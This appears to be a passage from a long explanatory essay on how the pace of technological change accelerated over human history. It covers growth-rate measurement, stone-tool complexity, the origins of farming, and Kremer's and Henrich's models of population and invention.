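# The acceleration of technological change in human history and the sequence of general-purpose technologies

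## What is claimed, and how the pace of technology can be measured

Technological change is the invention, improvement and spread of ways of making and doing things. Economists use the word "technology" more broadly than most people do. CORE Econ's *The continuous technological revolution*, part of an online economics textbook, defines a technology as a process that turns inputs, including people's work, into an output, so a cake recipe is as much a technology as an oven. By this definition, technology progresses when the same output takes fewer resources. The textbook gives the example of lighting. In the early 1800s, an hour's work bought roughly nine times more light, from tallow candles, than it had in the distant past, when people burned animal fat in lamps. That gain had taken thousands of years. The compact fluorescent bulbs of 1992 were about 45,000 times as efficient as the lights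 of two centuries earlier.

Many histories generalise from cases like this one, and they tend to combine three claims. The least disputed is that technological change was slow for most of history and is fast now. A stronger claim is that the pace changed sharply enough for historians to date it. This could be false even if the first claim is true, because a gradual acceleration over thousands of years would also lead from slow to fast. The third claim is that a sequence of general-purpose technologies (technologies used across most of the economy that keep improving and make further inventions possible) caused the growth. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, wrote that whole eras of growth "appear to be driven by a few key technologies", and named the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. Knowing whether the change was sharp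 or gradual would not settle this third claim, since science, trade or thousands of small improvements might have caused a sharp break, and overlapping general-purpose technologies could produce a smooth record.

### Three dates for the break

Farming is the earliest candidate for the great break. Lasting moves to settled life, agriculture, cities and states began between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago, according to *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, and the last 10,000 years are only about 3% of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled world output as a series of growth modes, or long periods of roughly constant growth, and found a sharp transition to farming and a much smoother one to industry. If farming was the great break, it came thousands of years before engines or organised science and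 must be explained by domesticated plants, settlement and population growth.

The acceleration is conventionally dated to the British Industrial Revolution of the eighteenth century. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper for that year's Nobel economics prize, dates it there too. It reports that incomes in Britain and Sweden barely grew between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries, but have grown by around 1.5% a year over the past two hundred years. A break at this point would imply that something about eighteenth-century Britain started a process that electricity and computers continued. Joel Mokyr, one of the laureates, thinks it was a new exchange between knowledge of which techniques work and knowledge of why they work.

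The economic historian J. Bradford DeLong puts the break at 1870. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress*, he called the growth since then unprecedented, even compared with the British Industrial Revolution. On this view, steam and cotton mills were a prelude, and the development to explain is the Second Industrial Revolution, the cluster of inventions from about 1870 to 1914 that includes electric power, the internal combustion engine, cheap steel and synthetic chemicals. This view supports the case for electrification, but the date alone does not establish it. Edison's lamp dates from 1879, so electric light cannot have caused a jump in 1870 itself.

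### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the change in a quantity over a period, as a percentage of its starting level. The doubling time is the number of years the quantity takes to double at that rate. For a yearly rate *g*, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), or roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after a 70-year life | Multiple after a century |
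|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 1,400 years | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 0.5% | about 140 years | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1% | about 70 years | 2 | 2.7 |
| 2% | about 35 years | 4 | 7.2 |

Both ends of the table match real cases. DeLong (2026), in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, guesses that the human population rose from 5 million 10,000 years ago to 500 million 400 years ago. That hundredfold rise over 9,600 years comes to about 0.05% a year, too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. American output per worker, by contrast, grew about 1.6% a year after the Civil War. DeLong (1998), in *How Fast Is Modern Economic Growth?*, calculated that at this rate it doubled every 44 years, and had doubled three times by the time he wrote.

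Growth is exponential when its percentage rate, and therefore its doubling time, stays constant. It is superexponential when the percentage rate rises, so that doubling times shorten. In hyperbolic growth, which is one form of superexponential growth, the rate is proportional to a power of the level already reached. Suppose the rate is proportional to the level itself, and the first doubling takes 1,000 years. The next takes 500, the one after that 250, and so on. These times add up to 2,000 years, at which point the quantity becomes infinite. An exponential curve never does this. No real quantity can become infinite (the best-fitting hyperbola in Hanson's data did so in 2004), but a hyperbola may still describe a long stretch of the past. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes the world economy as superexponential in a looser sense, meaning that it doubled faster, on average,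 as it grew larger. World output in 2019 was 74 trillion dollars, twice that of 2000, which works out at about 3.7% growth a year.

Graphs cause much of the confusion between these forms. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at 2% a year for 350 years doubles ten times, reaching about 1,024. Halfway through, it is only 32, or 3% of its final height, so on a linear scale the line is still near the bottom of the graph. Half of the final height comes from the last 35 years. A reader sees stagnation and then a take-off, although the growth rate never changed, and would see the same take-off at the right-hand edge if the graph had stopped a century earlier.

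A logarithmic scale, also called a ratio scale, removes the illusion by giving every doubling the same vertical distance. Constant growth, *y* = *y*₀(1 + *g*)ᵗ, becomes the straight line log *y* = log *y*₀ + *t* log(1 + *g*), whose slope depends only on the growth rate. Marginal Revolution University's *Growth Rates Are Crucial* notes that 1% of 100 is 1 and 1% of 1,000 is 10, so on an ordinary scale a bigger economy seems to grow faster even when the growth rate is the same. On a ratio scale, a real acceleration appears as a bend. The lines for China and India in CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, for example, become slightly steeper after each country's economic reforms. The "hockey stick" of world income on an ordinary scale is therefore weak evidence for a break, which should be judged by whether, and how abruptly, the line bends on a ratio scale.

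Even then, which break is biggest depends on whether one compares growth rates by their ratio or by the difference in percentage points. In Hanson's preferred model, the doubling time of world output fell from about 224,000 years among foragers to about 900 among farmers. The growth rate rose about 250-fold, but only from about 0.0003% to 0.08% a year. DeLong, measuring a different quantity, sees a jump at 1870 that is at most about sixfold but adds around 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to transform a society within one lifetime. Some of the disagreement over dates is about which of these comparisons should count.

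### What stands in for technology

Nobody can measure technology directly, because inventions as different as the plough and the vaccine have no natural unit in common. Researchers use proxies instead, but factors other than technology also affect each of them.

| Yardstick | Why it is not technology itself |
|---|---|
| Complexity of tools | Stone lasts while wood, cord and hide mostly rot, and a more complicated tool is not always a better one. |
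| Population | Disease, climate and war also move it, and it stops tracking technology once incomes rise. |
| Output | It also grows when there are more people, machines or fields. |
| Productivity | Schooling, reorganisation and fuller use of old machines raise it too. |
| Counts of inventions | Somebody has to choose what goes on the list and whether a zip counts as much as a steam engine. |
| Performance and price | Each series covers a single device or service and leaves out the rest of the economy. |
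| Speed of adoption | Income, schooling, infrastructure and law affect how quickly people take up even a very good invention. |

Population can be used to measure technology because of the idea of a Malthusian economy, named after Thomas Malthus, who published his essay on population in 1798. In such an economy, a better plough or a new crop first makes people a little richer. More children then survive, each family has less land to work, and income per person drifts back to near subsistence, leaving a larger population. DeLong's rule of thumb in the interview was that technology improving by 5% a century supports population growth of about 10% a century with no lasting gain in income.

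Flat incomes before 1800 cannot show whether technology was improving, though they are often taken as evidence that almost nothing happened. In a Malthusian economy, incomes would stay flat either way. DeLong's *The False Calm Before Steam* makes this objection to the writer Steven Landsburg, who had said that for some 99,800 years "nothing happened". DeLong argues that capability rose throughout that time and that population growth absorbed the gains. His own figures still make the ancient pace extremely slow, so his objection is consistent with the claim that change used to be slow.

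Gross world product, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, seems a broader measure, but direct estimates go back only a century or two. Hanson explains that for earlier periods DeLong inferred output from population, using an assumed relation between population growth and income per person. The long-run series for output and population are therefore largely the same series, so their agreement confirms nothing. Output is also a poor measure of the gains from new goods. By the usual estimate, people today are about 16 times as rich as their preindustrial ancestors. DeLong tried multiplying that by a tenfold gain in the variety of goods and a fourfold gain in lifespan, which gives 640, and then wondered what such a number could mean.

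Productivity is a closer measure of technological change. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it rises when workers get more equipment, even if nothing new has been invented. Total factor productivity is meant to remove that effect by comparing output with all measured inputs together. Growth accounting estimates its growth by subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. For example, if output grows 3% a year, capital 3% and hours worked 1%, and capital earns a third of all income, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3% is the growth of total factor productivity.

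Economists usually treat this remainder as technology, but it also includes errors in the other figures, gains from scale, and the effects of booms and slumps. It can also miss some of technology's contribution, because when a new machine prompts firms to invest, growth accounting credits much of the resulting output to capital. The calculation needs decent records of capital and hours worked, so it cannot be done for most of history.

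DeLong tries to address both the Malthusian problem and the lack of records with an index of technology. He multiplies average world income by the square root of population, so the index grows at the rate of income growth plus half the rate of population growth. If income is flat, a hundredfold rise in population counts as a tenfold rise in technology. He does not insist on the square root and asks critics for a better idea. A power of zero would make the index equal to income per person, and a power of one would make it equal to total output. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour (2022), he gives the index's doubling time as 2,000 years before 1500, 500 years from 1500 to 1770, 150 years from 1770 to 1870, and 35 years since.

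DeLong calls these figures guesses, and they vary. For the century before 1870, *The False Calm Before Steam* gives both 0.33% and 0.45% a year, while the 2026 notes give 80% over a slightly different century, or about 0.6% a year. With roughly 2% a year afterwards, the rate rose by a factor of between three and six, a large acceleration whichever figure is used. There is much less evidence for his claim that the jump was "more or less" discontinuous. Comparing the average for one era with the average for the next will always show a step, even if the rate climbed gradually through both. In the interview he put growth between 1870 and 1913 at 1.7% a year, below his figure of at least 2.1% for the whole period since 1870, so part of the rise must have come after 1913.

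### Adams, von Neumann and the law of acceleration

People proposed a law of acceleration well before they had any of these series. The American historian Henry Adams set one out in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, using coal as his measure. He roughly estimated that the world's power from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. He checked this against ocean steamers. A ship of 1905 had 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gives 234 for 1835, which he considered accurate enough.

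Doubling every ten years is fast, about 7% a year, but it is exponential growth at a constant rate. The acceleration in Adams's law came from the slower growth he assumed before 1800, where he had no figures. He suggested a doubling period of twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century, remarked that "theory may assume what it likes", and applied the same rate back to 1400 for convenience.

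Adams went further five years later in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He supposed that each phase of human thought lasts the square root of the length of the phase before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would give way to an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and then to an "ethereal" one of about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, the limit would move to about 2025. The rule has no physical meaning because its result depends on the unit of time. Measured in months, the mechanical phase lasts 3,600, and the square root is 60 months, or five years. Adams left it to physicists to determine the real values and allowed that a long stationary period might follow instead. His suggestion that a physicist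 might end the mechanical phase at about 1870, when the dynamo set society on a new course, has held up better and is an early form of the case for electrification.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace a line from Adams through the mathematician John von Neumann to Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who later popularised the idea of a technological "singularity". Von Neumann's place in that line rests on one sentence in an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The wording is Ulam's summary, and he gives no data or date. If "singularity" carried its mathematical sense of a point where a function breaks down, the remark implies something like the hyperbola above, because exponential growth has no such point.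 Von Neumann's own 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology*, also describes an accelerating industrial revolution, but there he worried about a geographical limit, that technology had outgrown the room available for it on the globe.

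## Stone tools, farming and metals: the archaeological record

Stone tools are the longest record of technology, covering about three million years before farming began. This record also avoids the circularity of the long-run output series, because archaeologists can date and examine the tools directly instead of inferring technology from population.

*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews the current African dates. The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, where hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) struck large, sharp flakes off blocks of stone. In the Oldowan tradition, toolmakers held the block, or core, in one hand and struck it with a stone held in the other. Handaxes are larger tools, flaked on both faces to give a long cutting edge. Toolmakers shaped prepared cores in advance so that a later blow would remove a flake of a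 planned form. The best-known technique is the Levallois method. Composite tools join separate parts, such as a stone point and a wooden shaft. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places them in the later part of the handaxe era but gives no closer date. The last three rows of the table follow *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* (Dow and Reed, 2008).

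| Earliest known appearance | Years ago | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | 3.3 million | |
| Oldowan flaking | 2.9 million | 400,000 years |
| Handaxes | 1.76 million | 1.1 million years |
| First prepared cores | 900,000 | 860,000 years |
| Composite tools | between 750,000 and 125,000 | too loosely dated to say |
| Levallois cores | about 300,000 | 600,000 years after the first prepared cores |
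| Blade toolkits of the Upper Palaeolithic | about 45,000 | about 255,000 years |
| Plant cultivation | 13,000 to 11,600 | just over 30,000 years |
| Metals, writing and cities | within the last 10,000 | under 13,000 years |

Hominins were also making bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, using fire by 780,000 years ago, and building with wood by 400,000 years ago.

New finds can only push a first appearance further back. Key used the spacing of known sites to estimate that toolmaking probably began 3.89 million years ago, almost 600,000 years before Lomekwi 3. If that is right, the slow early stage was even longer. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* describes a site in Kenya, Namorotukunan, with Oldowan tools in layers 2.75, 2.60 and 2.44 million years old, so hominins there were making the same general kind of tools 300,000 years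 apart. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gaps between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that toolmakers kept losing the craft and having to reinvent it, which is one possible explanation for such slow change.

### Counting the steps in a tool

A list of milestones depends on who chooses them. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, instead counted the distinct steps used to make each kind of tool. They worked from published descriptions of 62 toolmaking sequences at 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*. An earlier version of the study, Paige's *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022), lists 33 possible steps, including striking with a hard hammer, rotating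 the core, heating the stone so that it flakes better, and pressing flakes off instead of striking them. Each step counts only once, even if the toolmaker repeats it.

To interpret the step counts, Paige and Perreault set baselines for how many steps a toolmaker can manage without inherited knowledge. Chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil in two steps. Those in the Republic of Congo fray, split and trim plant stems to fish for termites, which Paige counts as six steps. In another experiment, people struck flakes from randomly chosen points on a core, with no finished tool in mind, and still produced objects resembling handaxes and prepared cores in at most five steps. The 2024 study also used tools made by untrained people. The baselines range from one to six steps.

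From 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, hominins made their tools in two to four steps. Over the next 1.2 million years they used four to seven steps, a range that largely overlaps with the baselines. After about 600,000 years ago they used 5 to 18, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives 19 for the most elaborate case, a blade made in Finland around 10,000 years ago. The maximum number of steps therefore rose by one every 400,000 years in the middle period, and by one about every 55,000 years afterwards.

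In cumulative culture, each generation adds to what it learned from the last, until people use techniques that nobody could have invented alone in one lifetime. Sustained technological progress depends on this process. Paige and Perreault date its start to roughly 600,000 years ago because tools first became significantly more complex then than the baselines for toolmaking without cumulative culture.

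The date depends on the test, however. In his 2022 version, which had 56 sequences, Paige dated the passing of the baselines by hominins to 1.8 million years ago, because one site of that age had a seven-step sequence, one more than the chimpanzees' six. The later date marks when long sequences became common.

The increase in the maximum could also partly reflect sample size, since only 12 of the 56 sequences were older than 770,000 years and a larger sample will usually have a higher maximum even if nothing has changed. The median is less sensitive to sample size, and it also doubled, from five steps before about 800,000 years ago to ten between then and the end of the last ice age. The conclusion that tools became more complex is therefore fairly secure.

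The evidence that the pace of change shifted is weaker. Paige fitted a model in which the rate of new record lengths changed once, and estimated that the change happened between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. He then allowed for errors in dating and counting, and removed some recent sites to match the scarcity of old ones. The last million years remained the most likely time for a change, but the range widened to cover almost the whole 3.3 million years.

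Step counts are also of little use for the period after farming began. The median for the last 12,000 years is 11.5, barely higher than before, although people in that period learned to smelt metal and to write. By then people were inventing things that a count of flaking techniques does not include.

### Rates and the length of the interval

Comparing the pace of distant and recent periods raises a further difficulty. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in the sizes of artefacts, mostly from North America, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. The artefact measurements included the length of projectile points, the thickness of pots and the diameter of clay pipe stems. If a size changes from *x*₁ to *x*₂, its rate of change in darwins is the absolute difference between ln *x*₂ and ln *x*₁, divided by the time between the two measurements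 in millions of years.

The measured rate of change was lower over longer intervals. Artefacts typically changed at about 22,000 darwins over one year, or 2.2%. Over 1,000 years, they changed at about 350 darwins, or 42% in total. If the one-year rate had continued in one direction for 1,000 years, a pot would have become more than three billion times as thick.

The sizes of objects drift back and forth, and most objects stop working if they become too big or too small. If arrowheads lengthen from 40 to 44 millimetres in one century and return to 40 in the next, an archaeologist with dated samples 100 years apart finds two changes of about 10%, while one with samples 200 years apart finds none.

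This can make change appear to accelerate even if its real pace was constant, because older finds tend to have dates that are further apart. In Perreault's data, artefacts a hundred times older have measured rates of change about a third as high, and he concludes that interval length explains at least part of the apparent acceleration. When he compared rates over intervals of the same length, he still found that artefacts change faster than animals' bodies, about 50% faster over one year and almost six times as fast over 1,000 years.

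The effect cannot explain the whole acceleration. Perreault measured sizes, and changes in size can reverse and cancel out over a long interval, whereas inventions that people keep accumulate. The effect also disappears when the intervals being compared are equal. Metals, writing and cities all appeared within the last 10,000 years, and archaeologists know of no earlier 10,000-year period with anything comparable. The effect is a more serious problem for finer comparisons, such as whether toolmakers innovated faster 45,000 years ago than 200,000 years ago.

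### Why foragers changed so little

Perhaps early hominins lacked the bodies and minds for faster progress. Key describes how hands and tools evolved together. By 1.42 million years ago, for example, *Homo erectus* had a projection on one hand bone that braces the hand against the forces of heavy tool use. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human lineage*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) assessed what kind of teaching each of 103 Stone Age practices would have required. They concluded that hominins could explain things to one another by 600,000 years ago, perhaps by combining gestures with speech, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language.

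Biology explains the slow change of the first few million years well, but it doesn't explain well the long wait between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first farmers. Dow and Reed point out that even if the modern brain were only 40,000 years old, a controversial view, people would have had it for tens of thousands of years while making very limited progress. *Homo sapiens* also didn't stand out in toolmaking at first. Paige found no significant difference between the number of steps in Neanderthal toolmaking (9 to 13) and in that of ice-age *Homo sapiens* (7 to 15), although he had only 17 sequences to compare.

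The economists Dow and Reed look to climate and incentives instead. They dispute that forager populations grew steadily. Common estimates of prehistoric world population multiply the inhabited area by the population density of modern foragers, so they rise whenever people settle a new continent, even if tools have not improved. The slow growth that Hanson found among foragers may therefore partly reflect migration. Studies of single regions mostly show populations that stayed level for thousands of years or rose and fell with the climate. Compound growth also supports their case, because a population growing at only 0.01% a year would multiply about 180 million times in 190,000 years, so average growth must have been very close to zero.

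They call their explanation a stagnation trap. Foragers become very good at harvesting the foods they already use, until there is little left to improve. They get no better at harvesting other foods because that takes practice, and without skill those foods are not worth the effort.

In the mathematical version, a harvesting technique is a string of *Q* ones and zeros, of which *q* match the best possible technique. Children copy adults, make occasional errors, and keep any error that works better. The probability that the next generation gets one more digit right is

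1 − exp[−λ*n*ρ(*Q* − *q*)],

where λ reflects how often copying errors occur, *n* is the labour spent on that food, and ρ is the size of the next generation relative to this one. Suppose that the population is stable, so that ρ is 1, and that λ*n* is 0.01. With ten digits still wrong, the chance of an improvement is about 10% per generation. With one digit wrong it is 1%. If nobody harvests the food, *n* is zero and so is the chance of improvement, however much there is to learn.

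A better climate can free people from the trap. As the population grows, extra labour on the usual foods brings in less and less, so people turn to foods they had ignored. They get better at using these foods with practice, and may keep using them when the climate worsens again. A decline in one staple can also free people from the trap if they master a substitute before their numbers fall too far, but an equal decline in every food only shrinks the population.

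Some archaeological evidence fits this order of events. In southwest Asia, population rose before blade tools appeared about 44,000 years ago. People around the eastern Mediterranean were also eating more small, fast animals before they had the nets and traps to catch them efficiently. But the model is hard to refute, because in it both good and bad turns in climate can lead to invention. Dow and Reed also assume that people remember techniques they have stopped using, though they accept that skills could decay without practice.

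### Farming began more than once

Dow and Reed attribute the first farming to a worsening climate. Southwest Asia became colder and drier between 13,000 and 11,600 years ago, after a long mild period in which population had grown. People crowded into the few places with reliable water, where there was no longer enough wild food for everyone, and planting became worth the work. Cultivation may have begun in China and Mesoamerica in the same period, though Dow and Reed are less sure of this. By 5,000 years ago farming was spreading in all three regions.

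The case for a separate origin of farming is strongest in Mesoamerica. People had reached the Americas by about 15,000 years ago, before farming began anywhere, so they cannot have brought it with them. Mesoamericans also grew maize, which did not exist in Eurasia. China had land routes to southwest Asia, so the case there rests more on the crops, which were rice and millet rather than wheat and barley.

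People in the Americas developed farming independently within about 10,000 years of settling the continent, after foragers elsewhere had gone without it for well over 100,000. This suggests that farming depended more on conditions than on one improbable idea, which would be expected to start in one place and spread from there. The warmer, steadier climate of the last 11,600 years is one condition that all three regions shared. Existing knowledge was probably another. Just before cultivation began, foragers in southwest Asia were using more than 100 kinds of edible seeds and fruits, and already had sickles, mortars and grinding stones.

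Farming in turn gave people more techniques to improve. Foragers can only get better at finding, harvesting and preparing wild plants, while farmers can also experiment with planting, weeding, irrigation and breeding. Dow and Reed use this to explain why progress sped up even as the climate shocks that drive their model became smaller and rarer.

### What did not survive

Most of what people made before farming was probably not stone. The oldest wooden spears come from waterlogged, airless ground in northern Europe, and Paige doubts that African sites of that age could have preserved any. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures might go back further than 600,000 years without leaving a trace. Knowledge leaves even less evidence. Hawaiian craftsmen soaked the stone for their adzes in medicinal water to make it easier to flake, a step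 known only from written accounts.

Coarse dating also hides change. A single layer of soil can mix the rubbish of many generations, which blurs short bursts of invention and can make several simple techniques look like one complicated one. *Game-Changing Innovations* points out that closer study of supposedly static periods has revealed smaller bursts of change.

Erosion also destroys old sites, so short-lived early experiments are less likely to be found than recent ones. But Colagè and d'Errico cite work by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who tested whether better preservation could explain the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago and concluded that the increase was real.

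## Models in which larger populations invent faster

One possible cause of the long acceleration is population growth. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer built a model in which more people produce more inventions, and better technology then supports more people. This loop can make technology change slowly for hundreds of thousands of years and then quickly, without any change in intelligence, climate or institutions.

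The argument depends on ideas being what economists call nonrival, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. A plough is rival because only one family can use it at a time, but any number of farmers can copy its design. Inventing the design takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population ten times as large makes ten times as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

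### Kremer's model step by step

Kremer starts with a farming economy on a fixed amount of land. Output is

*Y* = *Ap*ᵃ,

where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. Because *a* is below 1, doubling the number of people on the same land less than doubles output. Income per person, *y* = *Ap*ᵃ⁻¹, therefore falls as population grows.

The economy is Malthusian, so population rises or falls until income per person is back at subsistence, *s*. Setting *y* equal to *s* and solving for population gives

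*p* = (*A*/*s*)ᵏ, where *k* = 1/(1 − *a*).

Kremer suggests that *a* is about 2/3, which makes *k* equal to 3. Doubling technology then multiplies population by eight. Output also rises eightfold (2 × 8^(2/3) = 8), so income per person stays the same. Kremer assumed that population adjusts in this way. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested the assumption in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They found that better technology went with denser populations but had no detectable effect on income per person.

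The last assumption is that technology grows at the rate *gp*, where *p* is the population and *g* is the research productivity of one person. Population grows *k* times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is *kgp*. A population twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate, which makes its growth hyperbolic.

### The population record

Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. This table is calculated from his figures, and its last column should stay constant if he is right.

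| Year | Population | Growth per year afterwards | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 4000 BCE | 7 million | 0.07% | 9.9% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 million | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.6% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.4% |

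Between 10,000 BCE and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. Allowing for how crude the data are, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population. This is very far from exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays constant.

The fit is much worse in between. From 4000 BCE to the year 1, population rose 24-fold while its growth rate fell slightly. Kremer's best-fitting line adds about 0.52 percentage points of growth for every billion people, which implies a rate of 0.004% in 4000 BCE. The estimated rate was 19 times that. This error hardly affects the statistics because it is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and twentieth-century growth rates are many times larger. The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates if every period counts equally, but only 62% if long periods get more weight. Kremer suggests that people settling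 new land might explain the fast early growth. The spread of farming seems at least as likely, and that would be a jump in technology, which his smooth model does not include.

After 1960 the relation fails altogether. Population grew by almost half in the next twenty years, which implied that its growth rate should reach 3%, but the rate fell to 1.8%. In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve into the future and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

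Kremer's explanation is that population takes time to respond to technology. While technology improves slowly, population keeps pace and income per person stays low. When technology improves quickly, population cannot keep up, so income per person rises, and above some level of income people have fewer children. On this account, the link between population and invention survived the breakdown of the Malthusian assumption. But without that assumption, population can no longer be used to measure technology, so population growth since 1960 cannot be used to confirm that the link still holds.

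### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares regions. At the end of the ice age, around 12,000 years ago, rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, and nearly ended contact between them. If larger populations invent faster, the larger regions, which presumably began with more people, should have had more advanced technology by 1500.

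| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their size. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farms, cities and calendars, and then Australia, whose people were foragers. Tasmania came fourth, lacking even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. With Flinders Island as a fifth region, it would be 1 in 120.

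These odds assume that the regions differed in no relevant way except size. Ashraf and Galor found that places with more wild plants and animals suited to domestication took up farming earlier, and that this head start still raised their technology and population density thousands of years later. The geographer Jared Diamond has argued that the Old World had the best species for domestication as well as the most people. If so, four or five cases are too few to separate the two causes.

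The model also predicts the regions' population densities less accurately than their order. When Kremer chose the rate of invention that would give the Old World its actual density, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate. That rate was also about six times the one implied by the world population record. Kremer lists fire-making among the skills that Tasmanians lacked, but this detail is doubtful. Taylor's *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania* points out that the archaeologist who made the claim in 1977 had no archaeological evidence for it.

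### Whether small populations lose skills

In Kremer's basic model, technology never declines, since even a tiny population makes some progress. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that Tasmanian technology declined because too few people were left to learn from one another. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 Tasmanians were using some 24 kinds of tools. Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and 15 in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools then disappear from the record.

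In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, but their results vary with a spread β, and now and then somebody surpasses the original. Average skill changes in each round of learning by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

where *N* is the number of learners and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the assumed shape of the spread. A larger group has a better chance of producing somebody exceptional for the next generation to copy. People keep a skill only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). A craft for which α is seven times β needs about 620 learners. At eight times it needs about 1,670, and at nine times about 4,550. Henrich put the number of Tasmanian learners at roughly 800, so they could have lost difficult crafts while still improving easy ones. Their stone tools did in fact become finer.

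Henrich doubts that the cold climate made the missing tools useless. The people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived further south in similar conditions, had sewn canoes, nets, and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues replied that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians continued to produce things that were harder to make, including woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. Vaesen and colleagues also objected to the copying rule, because a larger population has no advantage if children learn only from their parents or copy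 whatever most people do. They counted eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other possible influence on toolkits, such as environmental risk, and only two of these found an effect of population size.

In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) argued that the theory depends on how many people share knowledge, not on census population, and that foragers often share knowledge well beyond their own group. The theory also doesn't require everyone to copy the most skilled person. If learners do so only some of the time and otherwise copy their parents, skills change more slowly but the critical number of learners is the same.

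Evidence from outside Tasmania is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools in a sample of 40 farming and herding societies. Several laboratory experiments have also found that larger groups build up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes flew progressively further when each participant learned from one predecessor and did not improve when each learned from two or four, perhaps because participants had too much to remember.

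Tasmania is therefore a weak example of lost skills, since Tasmanians may have lost only one simple kind of tool. The difference between Tasmanian and Australian toolkits at European contact is better documented, and Kremer's ranking depends only on that difference.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Kremer's assumption about invention runs into trouble in the twentieth century. If technology grew in proportion to population, its growth rate should have climbed after the Second World War. The growth of total factor productivity instead stayed level or fell. The economist Charles Jones had already proposed an amendment, which Kremer discusses at length. The yearly addition to technology becomes *gpA*^φ, so the growth rate of technology is

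*gp*/*A*^(1 − φ).

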